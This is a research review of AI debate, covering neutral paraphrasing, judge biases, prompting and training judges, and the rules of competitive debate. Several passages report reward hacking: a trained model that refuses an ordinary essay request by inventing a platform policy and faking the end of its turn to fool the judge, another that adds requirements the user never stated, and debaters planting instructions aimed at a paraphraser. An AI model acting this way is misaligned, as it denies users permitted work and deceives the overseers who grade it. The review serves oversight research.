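A program can do the simplest part of the rewriting, stripping out bold type, headings and lists, but changing tone or vocabulary takes a person or a language model. *Judging the Judges* recommends either stripping out formatting or telling judges to disregard it. In its tests, four of five AI judges preferred the formatted version of an answer 73% to 97% of the time, while people preferred it 57% of the time.

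Researchers have built most of the other parts for different purposes. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model rewrite two answers in a common style. The model writes a draft, answers questions about whether it kept the substance and the style, and then writes a final version. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 test questions, and two other models independently compared each rewrite with the original. The analysis excluded any rewrite that either model rejected, which left 262.

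A debate can't simply drop the 8% that fail. If the paraphraser keeps failing, the judge has to read either the original or a distorted version, and a debater who wants the judge to read the original could learn to write arguments that are hard to paraphrase.

Automated checkers are also fairly unreliable on individual texts. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), people rated the claims a model extracted from short passages and counted the claims it missed. An AI checker's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.6 for quality and 0.68 for the number of missing claims. That is good enough for choosing between prompts, but not for checking a single debate, where one missing claim can decide the result.

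### The well argument under a style guide

For the debate about the village well, a style guide might contain these rules:

- Use short sentences and everyday words. Keep a technical term only if the argument needs it.
- Remove formatting, emphasis, praise and insults.
- Keep every number, date, name and source.
- Keep the links between claims, such as "because" and "unless".
- Keep words that state how likely something is. Remove words that only insist on it.
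- Add nothing, even if it is obvious.

The plain version of the argument already follows these rules. The ornate version was:

> **The well is unequivocally safe.** Hydrochemical assay of the March sampling series returned **sub-threshold nitrate concentrations in eleven of twelve instances**; the solitary exceedance is self-evidently an artefact of the previous day's high-intensity precipitation.

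A plausible first rewrite is:

> The well is safe. In March, eleven of twelve samples were below the nitrate limit. Heavy rain the day before caused a false reading for the twelfth.

The debater objects to "false reading". An artefact often means an error of measurement, but the debater meant that rain had really raised the nitrate level for a day. The paraphraser corrects the last sentence:

> The well is safe. In March, eleven of twelve samples were below the nitrate limit. The twelfth was above it because it had rained heavily the day before.

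This is almost the same as the plain version, but it lacks the words "legal" and "probably". The ornate text mentions a threshold without saying whose, so the paraphraser can't call it the legal limit. "Self-evidently" could be a claim of certainty or mere emphasis, and the paraphraser treated it as emphasis. Paraphrasing even a simple argument therefore requires some decisions about content, whether or not a fully neutral wording exists in principle.

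A style guide also can't list every feature that sways a judge. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used one model to search for biases in seven small open models and found between 14 and 48 in each, including a preference for information that seems new. It counted a bias whenever altering the wrong answers raised the judge's error rate at all, so some of the biases may be noise. A general rule such as "use everyday words" will cover some biases that nobody has named, but probably not a preference for novelty.

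### Reducing arguments to numbered claims

In a stricter variant, the paraphraser extracts the claims and lists them with their sources. If the debater has attached the laboratory's report, the ornate argument becomes:

1. In March, eleven of twelve samples were below the nitrate limit. (Laboratory report)
2. The twelfth was above the limit. (Laboratory report)
3. It had rained heavily the day before. (No source)
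4. The rain caused the high result. (Inferred from 2 and 3)
5. The well is safe. (Inferred from 1 and 4)

This format leaves little room for tone, and the judge can see that claim 3 has no source and that claim 4 is only an inference. Debaters could also write in this format themselves. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* instructed its AI debaters to organise their answers into claims, sub-claims and objections, although the debaters still chose their own wording.

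Existing prompts for extracting claims suit fact-checking better than debate. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) prompts the model for short, neutrally phrased claims that a reader can understand separately, which would lose the links between them. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs the model to leave out hedges and citations. Under that rule, the more careful debater's version of the well argument would lose the word "probably", and the judge would see both versions state flatly that rain caused the high result.

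Splitting up an answer can also hide what is missing from it. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had AI judges decide how well a reference text supported an answer. On two sets of questions where completeness mattered, judges that split the answer into claims were less accurate than judges that assessed it as a whole. When judges instead split the reference and checked whether the answer covered each part, accuracy rose by 12.5 to 21.3 percentage points on one of these sets. On a small sample that Zhang labelled by hand, using a less strict standard, splitting the answer did slightly better. A judge in a debate usually has no reference text to split, so it would depend on the opponent to notice omissions.

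### When the paraphraser doesn't understand

A paraphraser that supervisors already trust is likely to be an older or smaller model than the debaters, so it will often have to rewrite arguments it can't follow. For example, it might change "for every patient there is a dose that works" to "there is a dose that works for every patient" because the second version reads better. But the second version makes a much stronger claim, that the same dose works for everyone.

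A checker with the same limitations may not notice the change. The procedure allows objections because the debater will notice it, but a dishonest debater can also object to get a favourable phrase back. The checker then has to decide which objections are genuine without understanding the argument.

A stronger paraphraser would make fewer of these mistakes, but designers would need good reason to believe it wasn't quietly helping one side. Establishing that a strong model can be trusted is close to the problem debate is supposed to solve, and designers who had such a model could probably just ask it the question. They could make favouritism harder by hiding the question and the opponent's argument from the paraphraser, though this would also make the text harder to understand.

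Each debater could instead rewrite its own argument under the style guide, with the weaker model only checking for violations. Spotting an insult or an unnecessary technical term is easier than keeping a proof intact while rewriting it. But the debater would then choose the wording, and would look for persuasive phrases that the rules allow.

### Repairs, lost qualifications and unequal treatment

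A paraphraser can also improve a bad argument. Suppose a debater writes that a witness lied because the witness was nervous. A helpful model might write that the witness was nervous and *may* have lied, which is more reasonable and harder to attack. AI judges make a similar mistake when they mark mathematics. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 64 student solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from an expert's by at least two points. In 26 of them the main problem was how severely to treat an error, and the model often gave credit for reasoning that wasn't there. A paraphraser with this habit might write the missing reasoning into the text.

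A paraphraser that drops qualifications harms careful debaters more than careless ones. Irving and colleagues suggested requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack weak evidence only if the debater had overstated it. If the paraphraser deletes "probably", the opponent can attack an overstatement the debater never made. The deletion can also make a claim seem broader to readers. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), participants took general claims to apply more widely than claims hedged with words such as "might".

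Models make errors like these even when asked for light editing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, with expert feedback on each. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, reversed the first claim, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It also removed "perhaps" and kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, which no longer follows.

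Abdulhai and colleagues also found that the models tended to shift the essays towards supporting self-driving cars. In a debate on that subject, the paraphraser would favour one side even if nobody intended it. When asked for a general revision, the models also used more emotional words, both positive and negative, than the students had. Some of these changes may be due to the feedback, which invited improvements, so a prompt that asked only for a faithful neutral version might do better.

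Even an unbiased paraphraser may treat the sides unequally if one debater writes in a style close to the target, because that debater's text needs fewer changes and is less likely to be distorted. Designers could check for this by having experts count the paraphrasing errors on each side, including errors that help a debater, since that debater has no reason to report them.

### Instructions hidden in an argument

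A debater can try to influence the paraphraser as well as the judge. It might add an instruction such as "editors should present this conclusion as established" to get the paraphraser to state the conclusion as fact. Or it might falsely claim that an independent reviewer has confirmed the argument. A faithful paraphraser would keep that claim, which might look more credible in neutral prose.

Training can produce such text unintentionally, as in the mathematics experiment where the solver invented a judge who approved its answers. Designers can label the debater's text as material to rewrite and tell the checker to reject any sentence addressed to a reader or about the verdict. But debaters trained on the judge's verdicts earn the same reward for fooling the paraphraser as for fooling the judge, so training will push them to find weaknesses in both.

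### How AI judges respond to rewritten answers

The closest test of the procedure, from September 2026, concerns citations. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also displayed source labels and similar signs of evidence. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time on one set of questions.

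Zhao and colleagues then had a model reduce both answers to fixed fields: the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning, missing support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. The judge saw only these fields and the question. This largely removed the judge's preference for citations, mostly by turning wins into ties.

They also tested whether judges could still recognise a better answer. In 100 further pairs, both answers were correct, but the one with citations left out a step. One question asked where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers said Coahuila, in Mexico, but only the one without citations explained how the group there is connected to the Black Seminoles. After normalization, the three commercial judges chose the more complete answer in 97% to 100% of comparisons. Strictly instructing judges to ignore presentation had worked far less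 well, because it led them to declare ties.

Rewriting could do little to improve accuracy on these pairs, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already chosen the better answer every time from the original texts. One of the fields also lists missing support, so the rewriting model may have done part of the judging, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. In a debate, filling in that field would mean making the opponent's objection for it. The method cost five to six times as much as ordinary judging.

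Other experiments used rewriting to reduce self-preference, an AI judge's tendency to favour its own answers. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) used questions from the same collection of stories as the reading-comprehension debates. In cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and a rival's was right, replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it as its own and more likely to choose correctly. For one judge, Mistral-Small-24B, accuracy in these cases rose from 26.8% to 33.5%.

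Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. This made self-preference worse. They suggest that a judge who can't go by style falls back on which answer it agrees with. If so, neutral rewriting in a debate might give more influence to the judge's prior beliefs as well as to the arguments. But the judge paraphrased only the rival's answer, so if paraphrasing made that answer worse, the effect would also have looked like self-preference.

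*Beyond the Surface* (2025) used a different model to restyle the text, and self-preference fell. For one small judge, it fell from 8.4% to 5.9% when the new style was humorous, so the improvement evidently didn't depend on neutral prose. The choice of paraphraser may matter more than the style. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that AI judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Rewriting only one side, or rewriting one side more heavily, could therefore create a new bias.

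Rewriting does little when the judge struggles with the reasoning itself. Mao and colleagues took 72 student solutions that an AI judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format. The judge was still off by at least two points on 64 of them. Some improvement was likely even by chance, because the researchers had selected the judge's worst errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* likewise concludes that the main limit in its debates is the judge's ability to verify claims.

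### SciStyleBench

Ji and colleagues built SciStyleBench (August 2026) from 600 research ideas in conference papers, using DeepSeek-V3 to write 15 variants of each idea. Some variants changed only the presentation, for example by making the idea sound grander or more certain. Others removed the idea's support, introduced a logical flaw or added useful detail, and a few combined a weak idea with persuasive language.

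The benchmark has three measures. The Style Bias Index (SBI) is the average of

|(J_style − J_plain) − (J_para − J_plain)|,

where J is the judge's score for a restyled, plain or simply paraphrased version. The plain score cancels out, which leaves the average size of the gap between the restyled and paraphrased versions. Random variation in a judge's scores therefore raises the index even if the judge has no consistent bias. The Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) is how often the judge scores a stronger idea above a weaker one. The Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) is how often a good idea in plain language beats a weak one in persuasive language.

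Ji and colleagues' remedy labels the style and leaves the text alone. A small trained model tells the judge what style an idea is in, how far that is from neutral, and what not to reward. Averaged over four general-purpose judges, the results were:

| Method | SBI (lower is better) | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Judge told to consider style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
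| Style labels from a large model | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Style labels from the trained model | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

The trained labels helped judges recognise good ideas much more than they reduced sensitivity to style. SBI rose in five of six settings for the two largest judges.

Under ordinary judging, the judges did no worse when the weak idea was written persuasively (0.554) than on the general test of substance (0.504). If rhetoric had been their main problem, they should have scored clearly lower when the weak idea was persuasive. Neutral rewriting might therefore have helped these judges little, though the two tests use different pairs and some of the weak ideas in the general test are also written persuasively.

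Ji and colleagues also had people check whether the variants kept their substance. For the variant closest to neutral rewriting, which strips out rhetoric, 38 of the 40 checked did. A three-round debate has six arguments to rewrite. If each has the same 5% chance of losing something important, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

### An experiment that would settle it

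The basic experiment would use questions with known answers and three versions of each debate: the original, a neutral rewrite, and a control in which the same paraphraser rewords everything but keeps the style. Each judge would read one version, chosen at random. Comparing judges' accuracy on the original and the neutral rewrite would show whether rewriting helped. If accuracy fell, the control would help show whether the cause was damaged content or the change of style.

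The debaters should be selected or trained to win. Rewriting can improve accuracy only if rhetoric helps the wrong side more, which is most likely when debaters have had many chances to learn what persuades the judge. In the detective-story debates, the correct and incorrect sides used rhetoric equally often, so removing it would barely change average accuracy.

The experiment would also have to be large. The AI judge in Khan and colleagues' debates was 76% accurate. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 81% at the 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 1,050 independent verdicts for each version. Rewriting existing transcripts would be less work to start with. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to use "persuasive rhetoric" as well as logic, so their transcripts should contain plenty of rhetoric to remove.

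The detective-story debates would be a good test of the paraphraser because Liu and colleagues gave both debaters the same story and told them to base factual claims on it. A checker could therefore compare each rewritten claim with the story. If rewriting removed the fallacies along with the jargon, the paraphraser would be repairing the arguments.

None of this would show whether rewriting still works when debaters are trained with it. To test that, researchers would have to train one pair of debaters with the paraphraser and another without it, then compare how accurate the two pairs' answers are. They could also run the trained debaters' arguments through a different paraphraser. If a debater then won much less often when arguing for wrong answers, it had probably learned to exploit the original paraphraser.

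## Telling and training judges to discount rhetoric

Telling the judge to ignore how arguments are written takes much less work than neutral rewriting, which needs a paraphraser that designers can trust. Debate researchers already give judges such instructions. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), the AI judge is instructed to disregard presentation style, speaking quality and rhetoric. In the mathematics experiment of Kenton and colleagues, the prompt for the judge that saw no critic includes the instruction "Ignore persuasive language".

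The same prompt also requires the judge to mark a solution wrong if it relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, and warns that the solver may cite results that don't exist. Unlike the general instruction, this rule tells the judge what to look for and what to do about it. But the lone solver still learned to fool the judge by writing imaginary reviews of its own work, which the rule didn't cover.

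A general instruction to discount rhetoric might fail for a few reasons. A confident tone may make a claim seem more plausible before the judge has written any reasoning, and the judge can't easily correct for an effect it hasn't noticed. A judge that can't check a proof also has little besides tone to go on. Or the judge may overcorrect and mark down good arguments for being well written.

### Rubrics, reasoning and swapped answers

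*Judging the Judges* compared nine prompting strategies on five AI judges, all from 2025 or earlier. To measure the judges' preference for formatting, it gave them pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (with headings, lists and bold type) and one in plain prose. The score is the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the plain one, so an unbiased judge scores 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10.

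The paper's finding that people only slightly prefer markdown comes from two readers, one of them its author, who each read 30 pairs. They agreed on 53% of the pairs, so their choices were close to arbitrary. Formatting may still help readers in some subjects. Claude Sonnet 4 always preferred markdown in mathematics and showed no preference in creative writing.

The main strategies were:

- Rubric: the judge scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before giving a verdict.
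- Reasoning first: the judge analyses both answers step by step before giving a verdict.
- Position swap: the judge compares the answers in both orders, and the result is a tie if the two verdicts differ.
- Ensemble: the judge votes three times with different amounts of randomness, and the majority wins.
- Combined: the judge uses the rubric and step-by-step reasoning, in both orders.

None of these tells the judge to ignore formatting, although the paper recommends doing so. It tested them on 400 ordinary comparisons, where the right verdict was the one people had given, and on about 200 adversarial ones, where the worse answer has some superficial appeal. These are the percentages of right verdicts:

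| Judge | Ordinary: simple prompt | Reasoning first | Combined | Adversarial: simple prompt | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

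With 20 combinations of judge and strategy, about one would look significant at the 5% level by chance, so the paper corrects for multiple tests. On the ordinary comparisons, the combined strategy's gains for Claude and Gemini Flash remain significant after the correction. Claude's gain from reasoning first remains significant in the paper's regression but not in its simpler paired test. On the adversarial comparisons, only Claude's gain from reasoning first remains significant.

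The combined strategy did badly on the adversarial comparisons at least partly because it could declare ties, which always counted as errors because one answer was always better. A debate needs a winner, so designers would probably average the judge's probabilities from the two orders instead of declaring a tie.

The better verdicts don't seem to come from ignoring formatting. The combined strategy raised Claude's accuracy most on the ordinary comparisons, but Claude's formatting score rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning first lowered that score to 0.49, but it also moved GPT-4o from near neutrality on length (−0.04) to a preference for longer answers (0.26), even though the extra text was mostly filler.

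### Warnings and self-criticism

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* tested its two more direct methods on newer judges. One method warned the judge about a particular bias. In the other, self-criticism, the judge assessed in writing whether that bias had influenced its first verdict and then decided again.

For three of the seven biases, the researchers made the wrong answer more impressive and the right answer less so. They gave the wrong answer invented citations, assertive phrases or professional formatting, and left the right one without citations, hedged or in plain text. The table shows accuracy on these tests and on an older test of length, with 500 pairs in each:

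| Judge | Method | Invented citations | Confident tone | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 78.8% | 99.0% | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| | Warning | 90.6% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| | Self-criticism | 84.4% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Standard | 71.2% | 92.4% | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| | Warning | 82.8% | 96.0% | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| | Self-criticism | 82.4% | 96.2% | 97.2% | 95.8% |
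| Gemma 4 26B | Standard | 51.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% | 76.4% |
| | Warning | 74.8% | 96.4% | 90.8% | 75.4% |
| | Self-criticism | 65.6% | 96.2% | 95.6% | 91.6% |

Self-criticism helped in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. Warnings worked better than self-criticism against invented citations, but slightly lowered all three judges' accuracy on the formatting bias. Of the 106 pairs with invented citations that Claude Opus 4.6 originally got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and self-criticism 28. In its critiques, the model typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still judged its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

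Both methods depend on knowing which bias to look for. When the researchers asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias" without naming one, the gain on length fell from 4.6 percentage points to 0.8, and the gain on citations from 5.6 to 2.0. The paper calls this general critique nearly as effective as the specific one, which is true for some of the biases but not for these two. Listing all seven biases restored most of the gain, but a trained debater would look for cues that weren't on the list.

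The three new tests also can't show whether the judge over-corrects, because the impressive answer is always wrong. A judge that distrusted every citation would score very well on them, but in the argument about the village well it would count the laboratory report against the debater who supplied it. Judges may also have already known many of the answers, which would explain why a confident tone rarely fooled them.

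### Training on attractive wrong answers

A judge can also learn from examples to discount a feature. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to resist 12 biases. Most concern how an answer is written, but others concern answer order and cues about the writer's race or gender.

To test assertiveness, for example, they took pairs of answers that people had already compared. A language model rewrote both answers, making the better one less assertive and the worse one more assertive while changing as little else as possible. They dropped pairs if a stronger model no longer preferred the better answer. A judge fails if it was right about the original pair and wrong about the rewritten one.

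The training data were mostly of a different kind. GPT-4o wrote new answers that contained subtle errors and strongly displayed the feature, and the judge earned a reward for choosing a good original answer instead. The table compares judges trained with and without these answers, all based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One type writes out its reasoning and the other only gives a score:

| Judge | Training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | Correct verdicts lost | JudgeBench |
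|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdicts | None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 37.1% |
| | Without biased answers | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 53.4% |
| | With biased answers | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 49.7% |
| Scores only | Without biased answers | 74.3% | 58.4% | 30.4% | 62.3% |
| | With biased answers | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 58.3% |

Training with the biased answers at least roughly halved the share of correct verdicts that the judges lost. Its effect on ordinary accuracy was small and uneven. Both judges dropped about four points on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with clear right answers. Of the benchmarks, JudgeBench is probably the closest to a debate judge's task. The scoring judge gained three to four points on two other benchmarks.

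But both trained judges did better on the biased pairs than on the original ones, and an unbiased judge should do equally well on both. Judges without the special training did worse on the biased pairs, so the rewriting hadn't made the better answer more obvious. The trained judges had probably learned to treat the added features as signs of a bad answer, since nearly every example with an added feature was a bad answer.

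The measure used by Zhou and colleagues doesn't detect this because it counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong. For the judge with written verdicts, about 8 verdicts in 100 changed from right to wrong and about 13 from wrong to right. If training has reversed the bias, an honest debater who cites sources and is rightly confident would be worse off than before. Designers could avoid this by training on pairs in which the better answer has the feature as often as the worse one.

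### Checking claims instead of summarising them

A judge can ignore rhetoric and still fail if it doesn't check the debaters' claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studied this with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer and defended it, and a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

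The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, the average of two scores, one for identifying correct answers and one for identifying incorrect answers. Each score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of answers the judge rightly put in that class, FP the number it wrongly put there, and FN the number it missed. A judge that accepts everything scores 0 on the incorrect answers, however few there are.

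Debate helped in three of five pairings. The researchers also had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge's verdict was correct, to see how often the judge had done its own checking:

| Debaters | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
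| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

They conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better at classifying answers than the judge is from the answer alone, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. Neither condition held in the last two pairings, so the experiment can't separate the conditions' effects. It also covered only five pairings, and nobody checked the reviewer's labels by hand.

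In one successful debate, the program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the sum is always at least 2n − 1. The judge then tried three nodes, found that the smallest possible sum was 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and saw that the program would try to build a tree with a sum of 3.

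In one failed debate, gpt-oss-120b's critic warned that the program gave the wrong answer for n = 0. The program printed 4 instead of 1, although the critic misstated the output as 0. Working through the program's three lines would have shown the error. The judge instead wrongly claimed that the program had a special case for n = 0, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Telling the judge to be sceptical doesn't reliably produce useful checking. The original prompt in *When does debate help a weak judge?* told judges to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example themselves. Removing these and similar instructions for Qwen3.5-35B raised its macro-F1 without a critic from 0.692 to 0.774 and barely changed its score in debates. According to the paper, the main effect of the sceptical prompt had been to make the judge reject more correct answers. In one debate,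 the judge overruled both debaters because of an imagined bug that the line above already prevented.

With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, removing the instructions lowered the scores, partly because the model then gave its verdict in an unreadable format more often. Designers therefore need to test a prompt with the judge they plan to use, on both answers known to be correct and answers known to be wrong.

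### Training a model against a judge that reasons

None of these experiments trained a model to fool the improved judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) did so in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using ordinary requests with no opposing debater. They taught small Qwen3 judges to imitate the scores of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Some of these judges scored immediately and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained other models on the small judges' scores and checked the results with the large judge.

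All the models trained on judges that didn't reason eventually learned to exploit them. Their scores from the small judge approached the maximum of 9 while their scores from the large judge fell. Making the small judge bigger only delayed the exploitation. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a custom rubric for each request didn't prevent it either, though the rubrics made that judge agree more closely with the large one.

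Training with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters raised the large judge's scores too. But one of the trained models, a Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to deceive the large judge as well. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, citing a platform policy against writing essays. It then marked the end of the response, praised the refusal as correct and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. All 100 answers that the researchers inspected used this strategy.

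The large judge's prompt already contained rules against such tricks. The researchers added others against this particular pattern and changed the prompt's format and structure, but the judge still missed it. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, on a public benchmark, where the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

A second Llama model, trained on a judge that compared pairs of answers, learned to add requirements to the user's request and meet them in its own answer. GPT-4.1 treated these as if the user had written them and could then mark the other answer down for not meeting them. Even after statistical adjustment for style, the Llama model scored 86.2% on the benchmark's hard requests, almost as high as OpenAI's o3.

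The small judges' accuracy did little to predict these results. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained on the large judge's written reasoning agreed with the large judge's scores only slightly better than one trained on the scores alone (0.859 against 0.851, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet models trained with the scores-only judge exploited it in ways that the large judge marked down, as did models trained with judges that didn't reason.

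In a debate, the opponent could point out that the policy doesn't exist or that the user never asked for the extra requirements. That would probably help more than another line in the prompt, if the judge checks the objection. But the opponent could learn the same tricks, so software should stop either side from writing text that looks like instructions or the end of a turn.

### Help for human judges

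Designers could give people similar help, as courts do when they instruct jurors, but researchers do not appear to have tested warnings, checklists or confidence weighting against rhetoric in AI debates. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment, noticing the manipulation may have protected some readers, but nobody had warned them about it. A warning could also cause more false alarms, which were already common among readers of the plain debates.

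A trial of warnings would have to be fairly large. Based on that experiment's margin of error, researchers would need roughly 650 warned and 650 unwarned readers for an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a warning that removed the whole 8.6-point shift, and about 2,600 in each group for the same chance of detecting the effect of one that halved it.

A checklist could target known mistakes, such as stopping before either side has rebutted the other, as some judges did in the New York University debates. It could also ask judges to rate evidence and argument separately from clarity, as Liu and colleagues had an AI model do when rating the quality of debates. But the crowd workers in Wu and Aji's study gained little from separate ratings.

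Confidence weighting gives more influence to judges who are surer of their verdicts. Suppose that two judges give debater A a 55% chance of being right and a third gives A 10%. A majority vote favours A, but adding up the log-odds gives 0.20 + 0.20 − 2.20 = −1.80, which favours debater B. This helps only if the more confident judges are right more often. If a debater's confident tone also makes judges more confident, weighting would increase the tone's influence. Designers could first measure how well each judge's confidence matches their accuracy on debates with known answers, as long as those debates contain the same kind of rhetoric.

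## Rules of competitive debate and of early AI debate experiments

Debate tournaments also tell judges to vote on the arguments, and they support this instruction with rules for the debaters. Students have been adapting to those rules for decades, and their experience gives some idea of what happens to a restriction when people compete hard under it.

In American policy debate, two-person teams argue for and against a proposal for government action. At the National Debate Tournament (2026), a college championship, each debater gives a nine-minute speech to build the team's case and later a six-minute rebuttal. After each nine-minute speech, an opponent questions the speaker for three minutes. At the end, the judge must name a single winning team.

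### How tournaments tie the vote to the arguments

Judges and debaters keep a written record called the flow, which lists each argument next to its replies. The 3NR's *Why Do Debaters Speak So Fast* (2020) reprints part of an autobiographical novel by Ben Lerner, a former champion, in which the judges hunch over legal pads and rarely look at the speakers. Judges who spend the round writing presumably notice less of a speaker's manner.

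The flow supports a convention that an unanswered argument, which debaters call "dropped", stands. Justin Eckstein, a former director of debate at the University of Denver, explains in Sounding Out!'s *Easy Listening* (2012) that judges treat a conceded argument as true. The convention prevents a team from ignoring the best objection to its case and discourages judges from supplying answers the team never gave. A related rule bars new arguments late in the debate. NCFCA (2025), a debate league, tells judges to disregard completely new lines of argument in rebuttals because the opponent has no adequate chance to respond.

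Under the National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2025), a debater who changes a quoted author's conclusion by adding or deleting words, such as "not", loses the debate and leaves the tournament. Debaters also lose the debate if they claim to have read a whole passage but skipped parts of it, replace words with an ellipsis that isn't in the original, or present a view as the author's own when the author described it only to refute it. An automatic quote checker would miss this last offence.

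When a debater formally accuses an opponent of faking or altering evidence, the round stops, and whoever is wrong about the accusation loses. This deters frivolous accusations, but less so among debaters who expect to lose. A debater who expects a 70% chance of winning gains from accusing only if the judge is more than 70% likely to agree. A debater who is almost certain to lose can gamble on a weak accusation, while one who is comfortably ahead may ignore a real distortion or raise it as an ordinary argument, which doesn't stop the round.

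In policy debate, judges also score each speaker separately from choosing the winner. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Policy Debate Ballot* has a box for a "low-point win", in which the winning team has the lower speaker scores. In World Schools debate, the scores decide the winner and include marks for style, according to the association's *World Schools Debate* instructions. A separate score lets judges reward eloquence without changing their vote, but it can't ensure that eloquence has no effect on the vote.

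### Speed and thin arguments

Debaters adapted to the time limits by talking faster. Glen Frappier, Gonzaga University's director of debate, told The Spokesman-Review in 2025 that speakers at the National Debate Tournament probably reach 350 words a minute. At that speed a team fits 10,500 words into its 30 minutes, compared with 6,300 at 210 words a minute, which Eckstein gives as roughly the limit for passive comprehension.

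Speaking fast helps because of the rule about dropped arguments. Cheshier (2003), then director of debate at Georgia State University, describes a negative team that opens with ten separate positions and plans to keep only the ones that the affirmative answers worst. The affirmative may then have to answer fifteen major arguments in one speech instead of the usual five or six. It can lose the debate by missing one of them, while the negative loses little by abandoning an argument. If a debater has a 5% chance of missing any given argument, the chance of missing at least one is 23% with five arguments (1 − 0.95⁵) and 54% with fifteen. In practice the 5% would rise too, because the debater has less time for each answer.

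Under these conditions an argument can be worth making even if nobody would find it plausible. Eckstein gives an example from the 2012 final, on American support for democracy in the Middle East. The negative argued that the plan would use up political capital that President Obama needed for trade legislation concerning Russia. If the affirmative had not replied, the judges would have had to accept that its plan led to nuclear war with Russia and human extinction. But the negative's argument would have failed if it had not answered one short reply, that Obama had no political capital to lose. Eckstein writes that debaters have no time to assess the credibility of each piece of evidence, so they rank evidence by how much it could help them win.

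Cheshier compares the result to a tragedy of the commons. Each debater gains by speaking as fast as possible, and individual judges have little reason to stop them. Most judges wouldn't vote against a team just for being fast, and a debater who spends twenty seconds complaining about speed has less time to answer arguments. Cheshier had long recommended that debaters refuse to answer an unintelligible argument and dare the judge to reward it, but had never seen a student try this.

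A former high-school debater told the USC Digital Folklore Archives that teams share their evidence so that others can read along, since people read faster than they can listen. The National Debate Tournament now prohibits debaters from trying to gain an advantage by reading so unclearly that others can't tell which parts of a quotation have been read.

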